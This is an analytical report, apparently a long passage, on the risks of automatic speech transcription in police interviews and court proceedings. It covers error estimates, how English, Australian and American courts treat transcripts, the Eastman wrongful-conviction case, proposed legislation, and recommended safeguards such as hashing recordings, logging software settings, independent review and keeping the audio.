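| Detector of invented text | No | About half | No | Unknown | Unknown |

The ratings for a human reviewer apply only if the reviewer listens to the whole recording. A reviewer who only reads the transcript may miss every failure in the table.

Combining checks helps most when they have different weaknesses. Language comparison and a speech detector together should find many translations and long omissions. Neither would detect plausible wrong words such as "Yeah I know", so finding those still depends mostly on a human listener.

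### An example: a 45-minute interview

How many of those errors might a reviewer leave behind? This calculation makes three assumptions:

- An officer and a suspect each speak for 20 minutes, with five minutes of silence.
- The software makes plausible errors that change the meaning at the rate in the York study, about 3.2 for every minute of speech.
- The reviewer corrects 40% of them, the share of participants who corrected "Yeah I know".

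The draft would contain about 130 such errors, of which the reviewer would correct 52 and leave 78. The table also shows results for other catch rates and for a lower starting total of 100, based on the York researchers' stricter definition of a change in meaning.

| Share corrected | Remaining from 130 | Remaining from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78 | 60 |
| 50% | 65 | 50 |
| 90% | 13 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

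The 40% is the weakest assumption because it is the share of people who corrected one particular error, which may differ from the share of errors that one person corrects. The German participants removed about half of all errors, but some of those were presumably nonsense and easier to notice. A careful reviewer with enough time to replay passages might do much better. The starting figure is also uncertain, and a system that made half as many errors would halve every number in the table.

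A second reviewer who also caught 40%, independently of the first, would reduce the 78 remaining errors to 47. In practice more would probably remain, because an error that sounds right to one person is likely to sound right to another.

Most of the remaining errors would probably not matter to the case. But if one in twenty did, the reviewer working alone would leave about four that mattered in a transcript everyone else believed had been checked.

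## How courts admit, correct and challenge transcripts

Courts in England, Australia and the United States follow broadly the same rule, that a recording of speech is the evidence and a transcript only helps people understand it. In *Butera v DPP* (1987), which McMahon and Fraser quote, the High Court of Australia accepted a transcript "as a means of assisting in the perception and understanding of the evidence". If software writes "yeah" during a silence, the court should therefore still treat it as a silence.

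The rule worked in *United States v. Smith*, where the judge listened to the recording and disregarded a wrong word in the transcript. But the rule protects a party only if someone plays the recording and has reason to doubt the text.

### Why juries often get the text

Haworth told the Lords Public Services Committee that the codes of practice for police interviews in England and Wales do not require a transcript. Police forces make transcripts by custom, and the prosecution then usually reads extracts aloud in court. Lord Blencathra, a committee member who had introduced the rules on tape-recording interviews as a Home Office minister in the 1990s, said everyone had assumed that courts would play the tapes, and he was horrified to discover that they often did not.

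Barristers gave the Public Services Committee practical reasons for using transcripts instead of playing recordings. Harpreet Sandhu KC, who represented the Bar Council, estimated that playing a suspect's interviews in a murder trial would take three to four days, much of it taken up by cautions and repetition. Lawyers can cut a transcript overnight, or mid-trial if the prosecution drops a charge, but editing a recording takes far more work. Some courtrooms also have such bad acoustics that nobody can follow a recording. Superintendent Kenny raised the concern that video may be unfair to suspects under stress, who may come across worse on it than on paper.

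These are good reasons to leave out most of an interview, but weaker reasons to replace the remaining audio with a transcript. Detective Inspector Kempshall told the Public Services Committee that clips can reduce a four-hour interview to ten minutes of key evidence, and that this had worked well in his own cases. Using clips is a fairly new option, as the Metropolitan Police had only introduced large-scale digital recording in the previous two years.

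Courts are more careful with the recorded interviews of vulnerable witnesses. The jury normally watches the recording, and if jurors need a transcript to follow it, the court takes the transcript away afterwards. According to Sandhu, this keeps recorded witnesses on an equal footing with those who testify live, whose words the jury doesn't have in writing. A written copy can give evidence extra weight, and when jurors receive a suspect's interview only as text, they have no recording to balance that weight.

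### How lawyers agree or dispute an interview record

Barristers on both sides usually agree on a shortened version of the interview record for trial. If they cannot agree, the judge decides. Sam Skinner KC, speaking for the Criminal Bar Association, said such arguments happen every week but usually concern only a point or two.

Most of these arguments seem to be about what the jury should see, not which words the suspect used. Finding an error in the words requires comparing the text with the recording. Skinner and Sandhu said they always do this before a Crown Court trial, working through the night if a case arrives late.

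When a typist has written "inaudible", Skinner described watching the video with the transcript, working out what the witness said, and amending the text with the other side's agreement. This may well produce the right words, but both barristers know the case and have read the same transcript, so their agreement is a weaker check than two independent transcripts. Software often leaves unclear passages unmarked, so a machine transcript could remove the prompt to listen again.

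Witnesses gave the committee different impressions of how many errors remain in transcripts. The barristers had looked for a Court of Appeal case about a miscarriage of justice caused by poor recording or transcription, and found none. Skinner could not point to a problem with the accuracy of suspects' interviews in the previous 18 years, but Kempshall said he regularly goes through transcripts at court and still finds errors. The lack of appeals is weak evidence of accuracy, because unnoticed errors do not lead to appeals.

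Even an interview in which the suspect says only "no comment" needs an accurate transcript. A jury may sometimes hold a defendant's silence against them if they later give an explanation at trial. To judge this fairly, the jury has to know what the police asked. Suppose an officer asks, "Were you in the bar?" and the software transcribes "bar" as "car". The jury may then think the defendant declined a chance to explain being in the car.

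Magistrates' courts, which handle most criminal cases in England and Wales, have too little time to check each case as carefully as a Crown Court case. Fiona Rutherford, chief executive of the legal charity JUSTICE, said a prosecutor there might have to prepare 15 cases knowing that only three will go ahead. In a March 2026 Commons debate, reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Court tribunal transcripts*, a speaker noted that magistrates' courts did not record their hearings, although the Courts and Tribunals Bill would require them to.

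Machine text can also affect a case before any agreed record exists. In September 2025 Detective Sergeant Ben Stephenson told the committee that typists still produced the record for trial, and that most Metropolitan Police officers could not use an automatic transcript to build it. But they could use one to write the interview summary that prosecutors read before advising on a charge. The defence later receives the typist's version and has no obvious way of knowing that police used an automatic transcript first.

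The force's specialist crime units were informally testing full machine transcripts. Kempshall said these arrived faster than a typist's but contained more errors, and had seen the software add a third person to a conversation. In a charging summary, such an error could suggest a witness or accomplice who did not exist.

### How detectives became experts

The rule is hardest to apply to indistinct audio, because jurors cannot determine what was said just by listening. Fraser (2021), in *The development of legal procedures for using a transcript*, traces how Australian courts came to let detectives provide transcripts of such audio. The practice began in New Zealand with *R v Menzies*, one of the first cases there to use covert recordings.

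The jury at the 1981 trial could not understand the recordings even after hearing them twice. The prosecution offered a police officer's transcript, and the defence objected. The judge at first refused to admit it, reasoning that transcribing English took no expertise, so jurors could listen repeatedly and do it themselves. The judge's second reason was that a police officer, unlike an expert, could testify to facts but could not give an opinion.

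The judge then listened with the transcript in hand and found it so helpful that he changed his mind. He told the jurors that it was up to them to decide what was on the recording, and to tick the parts of the transcript they agreed with and cross the parts they did not. The jury found the defendant guilty.

The Court of Appeal upheld this procedure in 1982. It reasoned that the officer had "qualified himself as an expert ad hoc" by playing the tapes over and over. The transcript was only an aid, so the final decision still belonged to the jury. The procedure let the jury use a recording that they could not have understood without help.

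Fraser argues that any ability the officer had came from knowing the case, which can also mislead, and not from repeated listening. Ticks and crosses make priming more likely, because jurors have to follow the text closely. Fraser thinks the judge was probably primed too, since he had found the recording unintelligible until he read the transcript. Nobody can now check whether the transcript was right.

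*Butera* extended the idea, although the case involved no police transcripts. The recordings were in several languages and so unclear that people apparently disagreed about whether some of the speech was Thai or Malay. The prosecution produced competing translations, and the trial judge let jurors have written copies to remind them of what they had heard read out. The High Court approved this, comparing a transcript to a chart that summarises complicated figures and citing *Menzies* with approval.

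Courts then applied the reasoning to detectives' transcripts of English speech. They kept the term "aide memoire", which means a memory aid, although a juror who cannot make out the words needs help hearing them.

The High Court also called the translations "transcripts" and saw no need for a written version in the original language, because jurors could not have read it. Fraser objects that a translation is only as good as the translator's hearing of the original, and that the other side should be able to check that step. The objection applies even more to software that translates when it should transcribe. A lawyer used to seeing English "transcripts" of foreign speech may not ask who translated the speech.

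Most Australian jurisdictions later adopted Uniform Evidence Acts, beginning in 1995. These let a party prove what is on a recording by playing it or by offering a document that "is or purports to be a transcript of the words". A machine transcript would seem to fit that description, however it was produced. Courts applying the Acts can also admit opinions from a person with specialised knowledge based on "training, study or experience", and they treat repeated listening as such experience.

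Software presumably could not qualify, because it is not a person. But a detective would have to play the recording many times to correct a machine draft, and under the reasoning in *Menzies* that could be enough to qualify. None of the three cases tested this.

### The Eastman transcripts

The third case shows most clearly how badly the procedure can fail. Colin Winchester, an assistant commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, was shot dead in 1989. Police suspected David Eastman, a public servant with a grudge against Winchester, and secretly recorded him whispering to himself in his bedroom. The audio was very poor, but their transcripts contained many admissions, including a direct confession.

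At Eastman's trial in 1995, speech experts for both the prosecution and the defence found substantial errors in the police transcript. The judge listened to the recording and still allowed the jury to use the transcript. Jurors read it while the recording played and heard the experts' objections only afterwards. They convicted Eastman, and he received a life sentence.

The experts had made their own transcripts by editing the police version, which was normal practice at the time. Late in the trial, one of them began to suspect that this had influenced what he heard. He said so in court, but his concerns were dismissed. The experts also disagreed with one another, which made their opinions look no better than anyone else's. The court treated the points where they agreed with the police as support for the police transcripts as a whole.

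In 1997 the Federal Court upheld the conviction. It accepted the trial judge's own listening as confirmation that the transcripts were reliable enough for the jury. It also agreed that a defendant who disputes the police version should easily be able to supply the right words, and that failing to do so tends to support the police. But few people remember exactly what they muttered months or years earlier. Fraser adds that the burden of proof is on the prosecution, not the defendant.

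Fraser's follow-up study, *The Eastman transcripts* (2024), describes a later inquiry into the case. The inquiry's 2014 report opened with an account of the evidence taken from the 1997 judgment, including samples of the transcripts. Brian Martin, who headed the inquiry, noted that the recordings were largely indecipherable but considered it outside his role to decide whether the prosecution had interpreted them correctly. As the disputed words passed from trial to appeal to inquiry, people at the later stages largely relied on what others had written.

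The inquiry did find serious flaws in other evidence, above all the gunshot residue that supposedly linked Eastman's car to the murder. This led to a retrial in 2018. The prosecution's original expert prepared new transcripts for it, and both sides now took care to avoid priming. Few of the incriminating passages remained, and the defence disputed those. The jury acquitted Eastman, who had spent 19 years in prison and later received more than $7 million in compensation.

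Fraser was the defence's transcription expert at the retrial and so is not neutral. The strongest evidence against the original transcripts, however, is that the prosecution's own expert no longer supported most of the admissions. The transcripts were probably not the only cause of the wrongful conviction, and the retrial jury also heard that organised criminals might have killed Winchester.

The retrial did not change the law. The court had quashed the conviction for other reasons, so no appeal court has ruled the transcript procedure unsafe, and later courts have followed the 1997 decision. Linguists have campaigned for reform since 2017. According to McMahon and Fraser, a working group of the Supreme Court of Victoria was considering the issue in 2023.

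### American rules on recordings and transcripts

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party that offers a recording or transcript in federal court must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. A detective who was in the room can do this by testifying that the transcript matches the conversation. For the output of a process or system, a party can instead describe the process and show that it produces accurate results. An average error rate might help meet that test, though it would not show whether the software got the disputed sentence right.

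Rule 1002 generally requires the original recording if a party wants to prove what is on it. This "best evidence" rule has two limits. It does not stop a detective from testifying from memory about what a suspect said, because that testimony describes the conversation, not the recording. And Rule 1004 allows other evidence, which could include a transcript, if the original is lost or destroyed, unless the party offering the evidence acted in bad faith. A machine transcript could therefore become the main proof of a conversation when the recording is no longer available to check it against.

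If the recording exists, judges often let jurors read a transcript as they listen. In *United States v. Robinson* (1983), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan ranked three ways to do this. Ideally, both sides agree on the text. Failing that, the person who made the transcript vouches for it and the judge compares it with the recording. The least favoured option is to give jurors both sides' versions. Under the second option, if software made the transcript, someone else has to vouch for it, and that person may have read the text before hearing the recording.

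The official record of a hearing has a stronger legal status. Under the federal Court Reporter Act, a transcript certified by the reporter, or by another person assigned to produce the record, counts as correct unless someone shows otherwise. The machine transcript in *Smith* had no such certificate.

The certificate's value depends on how carefully the reporter checked the transcript. A reporter who only skimmed a machine draft could sign a certificate like the one Tina Riedel signs in Ohio after checking the whole recording, and a reader would see no difference between the certificates.

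A party that finds a mistake in the record can ask for a correction under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 10(e). If the parties disagree about what happened at trial, the trial court decides. If the record leaves out or misstates something important by accident, the parties can agree on a correction, or either the trial court or the appeals court can order one. When no transcript is available, the appealing party can write a statement of the evidence from the best available sources, including memory. The other side can object, and the trial court then decides what the statement should contain.

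This procedure works well for visible problems, such as a missing page or a sentence that makes no sense, but much less well for errors that read naturally. Appeals courts normally decide cases from the written record, and the lawyer handling the appeal may not have been at the trial. A new lawyer has no reason to query "I don't know that", even if the witness said "I didn't know that". If the witness or trial lawyer queries the line months later, the judge may not remember the exact words. Several federal appeals courts accept the trial judge's answer unless it is plainly unreasonable or deliberately false.

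### Proposed rules for machine evidence

A federal rules committee has proposed a new Rule of Evidence, 707, for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule was not in force in December 2026, and on the usual timetable for federal rules it could not take effect before December 2027.

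The proposed rule might not apply to most machine transcripts, because it covers only evidence that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. American judges would therefore face the question from *Menzies* of whether writing down what someone said takes expertise. For a clear recording in English, many would probably say it does not. The rule would more readily apply to a translation or a transcript of indistinct audio. If a party offers the transcript only as an aid to a recording, the other side would also have to argue that the transcript is itself evidence.

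A more specific proposal, the US Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), would set up a task force to report within 18 months, as would the House bill on the same subject. Senator Wicker's Senate bill includes the question of whether speech recognition "alters any comments" by people with a speech impediment, unusual speech pattern, accent or dialect. This is close to the central issue because it concerns changes to what people said, not only the number of wrong words.

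The task force would also consider whether a record made or modified by such software should carry a permanent label, and whether its metadata should identify the product, the version and any changes the software made. Those changes could be difficult to list when a model converts sound directly into tidy text, because there is no rougher draft to compare it with.

Four of the 15 members would be federal employees. The other 11 could not work for, or receive money from, companies that develop or sell AI. They would have to include a judge who has reversed a ruling because of a defect in the official record, and a member of a professional association for people who make those records. The bill does not treat that association's interest as a conflict, although court reporters could lose work to the software.

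The bill is still a proposal, and it would not itself require labels or metadata. Even if it passed quickly, courts would wait well over a year for the recommendations.

### The Lords inquiry and the police pause

The Lords inquiry into police transcription covered how police prepare, check and use transcripts of suspect interviews, witness interviews and forensic audio, as Scottish Legal News reported when the inquiry launched. Its witnesses knew of no national standard, and both the police and JUSTICE favoured one. Tompkinson knew of five forces that had started using automatic transcription. Greater Manchester Police had considered it but decided against it for interview records, partly because of errors with regional accents.

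Views on the technology were mostly cautious but not hostile. The Crown Prosecution Service saw real potential in it, provided there were safeguards for accuracy and data protection. Skinner welcomed anything that would make justice cheaper, but was sceptical given the lack of evidence that AI could transcribe properly. Harrington, in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, thought AI might have a place in a carefully managed process for clearer recordings, such as police interviews, but would not solve the problems of forensic audio.

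The Public Services Committee (2025) wrote to Sarah Jones, the policing minister, about police transcription on 2 December 2025. Jones (2026) replied for the government in *Letter from Sarah Jones MP To Baroness Morris*, dated 10 February 2026, which Parliament published on 25 February. Neither letter changes the law of evidence. Police transcription is also part of a wider inquiry into police technology that the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened on 25 November 2026. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) lists transcription among the ways police already use AI.

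By August 2026, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including the preparation of court statements. In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne reports that Alex Murray, who leads Police.AI, the national centre for AI in policing, called on forces to slow down and assess AI systems properly before using them in criminal justice work. The article does not name the body that issued the instruction, but Murray's call makes Police.AI a likely source.

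The article doesn't mention transcription either. An AI-written summary of an interview seems closer to the paused uses than a word-for-word transcript does, but many products create both. A police force that switched off summaries but kept transcripts would have to decide whether a "polished" transcript counts as a summary.

Despite the pause, Police.AI is developing AI tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* describes similar plans for tools that automatically summarise digital material.

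Thorne links the concern about AI to two cases. In one, West Midlands Police used information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about disorder at a football match that never took place. The force was preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting supporters, not evidence for a trial, but the false information looked like ordinary intelligence.

In the other case, a detective in Derbyshire is suspended and under criminal investigation over allegations that they told an AI chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review. When the article appeared in August 2026, the investigation was continuing and the detective had not been charged.

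The allegation has limited relevance to transcripts because it concerns the deliberate misuse of a chatbot, not a speech recogniser accidentally changing someone's words. The paperwork allegedly entered the system as ordinary police work, and the convictions came under review only after someone raised concerns.

### What a party must know before it can object

English lawyers, Australian courts and American appeal rules all deal with transcript errors in a similar way. One side identifies a passage and says what is wrong with it, and someone decides. This suits a dispute over a known phrase, but when software silently switches from transcribing to another task, nothing marks the passage that the objecting side would need to identify.

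Thorne lists questions a defence lawyer might ask about AI-made case material, including what the system received, what it produced, and whether someone checked every claim against the original evidence. He warns against asking the AI to explain itself, since the explanation may also be invented. For a machine transcript, a lawyer would also need to know the settings used to produce it. The table compares what a party needs to know with the labels and metadata that the Senate bill's task force would consider.

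| What a party needs to know | What it could then do | Listed in the Senate bill? |
|---|---|---|
| That software made or changed the text | Ask for the recording and compare them | Yes |
| The product and version | Look for known faults or run the recording again | Yes |
| The language, task and clean-up settings | Argue that the text is a translation or a tidied version | No |
| Whether someone checked all of it against the audio | Question that person about the check | No |
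| Whether the recording still exists | Show the court what the speaker said | No |

In England and Wales, an officer vouches for an interview transcript in a statement to the court. Nothing in the accounts that police gave the Lords suggests that these statements routinely describe the software or its settings. A defence lawyer could ask about the software, but would first need some reason to suspect that it had produced the text.

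Even a lawyer who knows the product and its settings may not know whether the software translated the speech, since Whisper can translate even when set to transcribe. To find out, the lawyer would need someone who understands both the software and the suspect's language, and would have to justify the cost before knowing whether there is an error.

Sometimes only the suspect can raise doubts about a transcript. A suspect who remembers saying "I think" can tell a lawyer that the words are missing, and the lawyer can play that part of the interview. If the police no longer have the recording, the court has to weigh the suspect's memory against a transcript that an officer has signed as accurate.

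## Which verification practices courts need

Most checks on a machine transcript depend on earlier steps. A reviewer can compare the text with the recording only if someone kept it, and an expert can trace the settings behind the text only if someone wrote them down. The table lists the steps in order, from buying the software to a later audit. Researchers have tested few of them as remedies, so the last column mostly rates the evidence that the problem each step addresses is real.

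| Step | Failure it addresses | Who does it | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the exact system on local recordings | Poor results for local speakers, rooms and languages | The buyer, with outside transcribers | 40 to 100 hours of work for ten hours of audio | Strong that results vary |
| Use separate microphones | Wrong speaker, lost overlapping speech | Police forces and courts | Equipment for each room | Moderate |
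| Hash the original file | Later changes and mixed-up copies | The recording system | Almost nothing | Mathematical, but narrow |
| Keep the first output and a log | Untraceable edits, wrong settings | The supplier, under contract | Some storage | Mostly reasoning |
| Listen to all passages relied on | Wrong words, inventions, omissions | Someone outside the case | Two to four times the audio | Direct, and discouraging |
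| Transcribe disputed passages independently | Priming | Trained transcribers or experts | Up to 100 times the audio | Strong on priming, little on the remedy |
| Disclose, play and correct | Errors that reach a decision | The parties and the judge | Court time | Individual cases |
| Sample and publish error rates | Faults repeated across many cases | An independent auditor | 20 to 50 hours a year | Little |

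### Before use

The buyer should test the product with the version and settings that staff will use, because a different speech detector or threshold can change the results completely. The test recordings should include local accents, interpreted answers, whispers and long silences. Harrington also lists noises typical of police interviews, such as typing and rustling bags. The test should also include speakers who are hard to understand, because in one of Harrington's studies Whisper got 30% of the words wrong for a man with a "mumbly" voice.

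Someone who has not seen the machine's version should write the reference transcripts. This work is the main expense, since careful transcription takes four to ten times as long as the audio.

Scoring should count errors by their effect on meaning. Suppose system A gets 300 of 10,000 words wrong and system B gets 500 wrong, but 12 of A's errors and only 4 of B's change the transcript's account of who did something, whether it happened or how sure the speaker was. B is the better choice for evidence despite its higher word error rate. Two people should judge the errors separately, because the judgements are partly subjective.

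It is less clear who will do this work for the police. Forces buy AI tools directly, according to the Home Office's *National Crime Agency and Police* (2026), a parliamentary answer from April. An earlier answer, the Home Office's *Law and Order* (2026), leaves ethical decisions about AI to individual chief constables. The 43 territorial forces in England and Wales could therefore each pay for the same test, or each assume that another force had done it. A national body could run the tests that all forces need, and each force could add tests with its own accents and rooms.

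Essex Police has done something like this for software that drafts police reports. By June 2026, 82 testers from the Essex and Kent forces had worked with 560 AI-generated reports, according to minutes of the county's Data Ethics Committee (2026). They had not used live investigative material that was going through the criminal justice process. That protects real cases but leaves open how the software handles real investigations, which tests on recordings from closed cases could show.

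### At capture

Each person in an interview should have a separate microphone recorded on its own channel, so that overlapping voices stay separate and nobody has to guess who said "yeah". A member of the Lords committee on police transcription suggested lapel microphones, but Detective Sergeant Stephenson objected that a suspect might hide one inside their body and need hospital treatment (Public Services Committee). Fixed microphones near each seat avoid that problem, and the Metropolitan Police's suites for interviewing complainants already have microphones around the room.

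Separate microphones won't make checking unnecessary. The York study used them, and the software still made errors in about 10% of the content.

Officers can also prevent some errors at no cost. Stephenson encourages them to ask for clarification when a suspect says something like "I didn't do nothing", so that the suspect's meaning is on the recording. Officers could similarly say aloud when a suspect has not answered. If the transcript then included an invented "yeah", the officer's words next to it would contradict it.

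When the interview ends, the system should save an original file that nobody edits and calculate its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from all the data in the file. The widely used SHA-256 method always gives a 64-character code. The code starts with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello", so changing one letter gives an unrelated code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the defence calculates the hash a year later and gets the same result, its copy is identical to the file the police hashed.

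The hash does not show that the file was genuine when it was hashed. Someone could cut out a sentence or add adversarial audio before hashing it. The hash also can't identify the speakers or show that a transcript is accurate. Someone able to replace both the file and the stored hash could hide a change, so a copy of the hash should go elsewhere, for example to the suspect's solicitor before they leave the police station.

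Converting a recording to another format changes its hash, even when the two versions sound the same. Whisper gave different words for compressed and uncompressed copies of the Australian band rehearsal, so the hash is useful for identifying which copy the software transcribed.

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) has long warned about tampering, and its *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that an untrained person with free software can alter testimony almost seamlessly. Experts who examine a recording check whether it is an original or an exact copy, whether anyone has altered it, whether recording stopped and restarted, and whether the file matches the recorder that supposedly made it. A hash makes it easier only to check whether copies match. If a defendant alleges that someone edited the audio before it was hashed,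 the court still needs an expert, who may have to listen for small changes in background noise, as the ABA Journal describes.

### At transcription

Police should keep the software's first output unchanged and make corrections in a copy. If an officer corrects the only version, nobody can later tell whether the officer or the software wrote a phrase, and the force can't measure how many errors its reviewers find. In June 2026, Essex's report-drafting software did not keep its AI drafts, though the force was working with the supplier, Axon, to change that.

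A log should record the hash of the audio, the product and model version, the language and task settings, any clean-up, and any prompt or word list. For each later edit, it should record the old words, the new words, the editor and the time. The word list matters because it can affect which words the system transcribes. The Irish Courts Service plans to supply its system with bespoke dictionaries to help with local speech, according to TheStory.ie. A dictionary of Irish place names seems harmless, but a list of names and drug terms from a police file could bias the transcript towards the investigators' theory.

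Such logs are not yet routine. In December 2025 someone asked Greater Manchester Police what it records when analysing audio and text, including prompts and edits. The force replied in *Freedom of Information Request* (Greater Manchester Police, 2026) that it held no such information, and that its forensic branch neither analyses audio nor uses AI. This is unsurprising, because the force told the Lords it does not use AI for interview transcripts. If it started, it would need a log from the first day.

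A recent English case shows how useful a saved instruction can be. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes *R v Gibson*, in which a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, aimed at the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal could read that instruction word for word, and called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It left the sentence unchanged because the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had given in the interview.

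*Gibson* involved deliberate misuse of a chatbot, not a transcription error. Still, the appeal judges could separate the victim's account from the rhetoric the software added only because records of both the interview and the instruction to the chatbot survived.

With a log, an expert can run the same version of Whisper again and check whether it translated speech it was set to transcribe, which the log alone won't show. Buyers will probably have to demand all this in their contracts, since Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE thinks it "unrealistic" to expect suppliers to redesign these tools themselves (Hilborne).

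### At review

Someone should listen to the recording of every passage that anyone relies on, and to the whole recording if the transcript will be evidence. Listening only where the text looks doubtful will not reveal a sentence missing from a passage that reads normally.

Harrington wants checkers who are independent of the case and know nothing about it, but at present an officer on the case usually does the check. Stephenson said that an officer who was not at the interview knows no more about what was said than anyone else reading the transcript. An officer who was there has a useful memory of it, and could list the times of passages that seem wrong and leave the wording to someone outside the case.

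Working conditions also matter. Harrington's list includes good headphones, a quiet room, proper breaks, a colleague to check the work and regular competence tests. None of these is expensive, but a police force that buys software to cut staff time may be tempted to skip them.

When the parties dispute some words, two independent transcribers should each write their own version of the passage before seeing the machine's version or either side's. The request to them should give only the start and end times, because a question such as "Does he say 'I did push him'?" suggests the answer. Nobody should compare their versions with the machine's text until both are finished.

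They also need a standard notation for unintelligible speech and silence. "[unintelligible, 2 seconds]" and "[no answer, 12 seconds]" are different kinds of evidence, and software tends to produce neither. If both transcribers mark a word as unintelligible, it should be marked that way in the agreed record, however plausible the software's output is.

Experts usually take weeks or months to transcribe indistinct audio and write the report, so Harrington proposes sorting recordings early, with a clear definition of which ones need an expert. The experiments on priming are good evidence for keeping the text away from transcribers, but nobody seems to have measured how much this improves accuracy.

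### In court

A party that relies on a machine transcript should tell the court that a machine produced it, because the court may not otherwise know. In an April lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), the speaker told family lawyers that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools.

Dolan and Hill suggest changing the statement of truth, the declaration at the end of a witness statement, so that the signatory has to say whether AI helped to write the witness statement. The House of Lords has introduced a similar declaration for written evidence to its committees. A declaration for a transcript could be more specific. It could give the name, version and settings of the software that drafted the text, and state who compared all of it with the recording and on what date. This would take about a minute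 to write, and someone who had only skimmed the transcript could not honestly sign it.

The court should then hear the recording of any passage that matters. In its charging checklist, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) already asks police for part of what this requires, namely playable extracts of key audio exhibits with the times of the relevant sections. Kempshall's practice of showing short clips beside the full transcript would extend the use of extracts to interviews at trial.

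Poor playback can force jurors to rely on the transcript. Richard Rhodes, the forensic audio expert, has seen courts play poor recordings over loudspeakers in echoing rooms, where hardly anyone could make out the speech. Harrington recommends headphones, a quiet room, a player linked to the transcript, and the chance to replay the recording during deliberations. Hearing the evidence also helps jurors who read poorly, and Harrington notes that about one in six British adults eligible for jury service has low literacy.

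Courts should make any correction before the jury sees the transcript. Harrington advises against giving jurors competing transcripts, because they may favour the version they see first, which is often the prosecution's. Judges can be primed too, and Harrington does not recommend who should decide. A judge could at least listen to the passage before reading any version, then hear from the independent transcribers. The correction must also reach everyone who used the earlier text, such as the prosecutor who approved the charge or a psychiatrist who relied on it in a report.

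### Afterwards

Courts and police forces should regularly check a random sample of transcripts and publish the results. Complaints are a poor substitute, because people complain only about errors they have noticed. The legal journalist Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that an academic review found the justice system measures AI's performance only by operational efficiency.

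The sample has to be fairly large. If an auditor checks 300 random one-minute passages and finds no invented text, the true share of affected passages could still be about 1%. The calculation uses the chance of finding nothing in *n* passages when a share *p* is affected:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With *n* = 300, *p* is about 0.01, so if inventions occurred at a rate above 1%, an auditor would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. Three hundred minutes of audio would take 20 to 50 hours to transcribe carefully, which is a modest annual cost for a police force. The published figures should show serious errors separately and include results for different accents and for interpreted speech. Someone other than the supplier or the managers who bought the product should do the audit.

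### How long to keep the audio

Nearly every step after transcription needs the recording, yet some tools used by social workers delete it after 30 days by default. Lefley warns that without the recording, a parent can't disprove a false note and could also safely dispute an accurate one. Disputing an accurate note is an example of the "liar's dividend", which means that the truth becomes easier to deny once everyone knows that fabrication is possible.

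Lefley describes a risk, and nobody knows how often either situation occurs. A social worker who typed a note can explain in court why each sentence is there, but nobody can explain a sentence that software wrote and the social worker missed during a quick check. Deleting the recording can therefore leave the court worse off than when social workers typed their own notes, even though those notes had no recordings behind them either.

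Thirty days is also short compared with legal timetables. Stephenson said that months or years can pass between a police interview and the prosecution's request for a transcript. A social worker's note may become important only when a council starts care proceedings, long after the meeting.

There are also serious reasons to delete recordings. Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal information no longer than they need it, and a recording of a family meeting can include children, health problems and accusations against people who aren't there. Some people may say less if they know the recording will be kept for years. Robert Webster, a family solicitor, told Today's Family Lawyer that even anonymised transcripts can identify people through details, especially in small communities. Recordings are harder to anonymise than transcripts because the voice identifies the speaker.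 NCRA also warns that criminals could use stolen audio to clone voices.

Storage space is a weaker reason. If each of the 1.5 million probation meetings that Justice Transcribe summarised in under a year lasted half an hour, uncompressed recordings at Whisper's sampling rate would take up about 86 terabytes. The three copies that NCRA recommends, one of them off site, would take up about 260 terabytes, or roughly a dozen large hard drives. NCRA adds that only 80% of drives last four years, so drives would need replacing over time. The larger costs are probably security, access control and the staff who answer requests for recordings.

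Courts need the full recording to check whether a transcript contains an invented statement. For example, to show that a mother said nothing about suicide, a court needs the recording of the whole meeting, because there is no single passage that could be kept as proof. Keeping only the important extracts is enough when the dispute is about a particular word.

A better rule would tie deletion to events instead of a fixed number of days. Recordings of police interviews should stay on file until the case and any appeal are over. In social work and probation, the agency could delete a recording once the person has read the note and had a fair chance to challenge it, unless the note contains something likely to matter in court, such as an admission, a threat or a risk of suicide. A dispute or the start of legal proceedings would stop the deletion. Allowing access only to resolve disputes would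 answer part of the privacy objection.

A family may still have its own recording after an agency deletes the official one. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that parents increasingly record social workers secretly, out of distrust or to get evidence for court. The Family Justice Council, which advises on family courts, suggests that agencies develop policies for offering open recording. If an agency deletes its recording while a parent keeps a secret one, only the parent has a recording, and the agency has nothing to check it against for edits.

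In criminal cases, the police and the CPS have already accepted much of this argument. According to Lefley, their joint operating procedure stresses the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. JUSTICE wants judges, lawyers, social workers, regulators and affected families to jointly develop a standard for family courts that takes account of privacy and storage.

### Where the professions disagree

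Forensic linguists and the Law Society both see the recording as the main safeguard. Harrington would use software only for first drafts of fairly clear recordings. New Law Journal reports that the Law Society asked for the audio to be kept and wanted the Crown Court study to examine fairness, confidentiality and staff training. The solicitor Katie Wheatley added that the study should find out how to verify accuracy and how to protect recordings of closed hearings.

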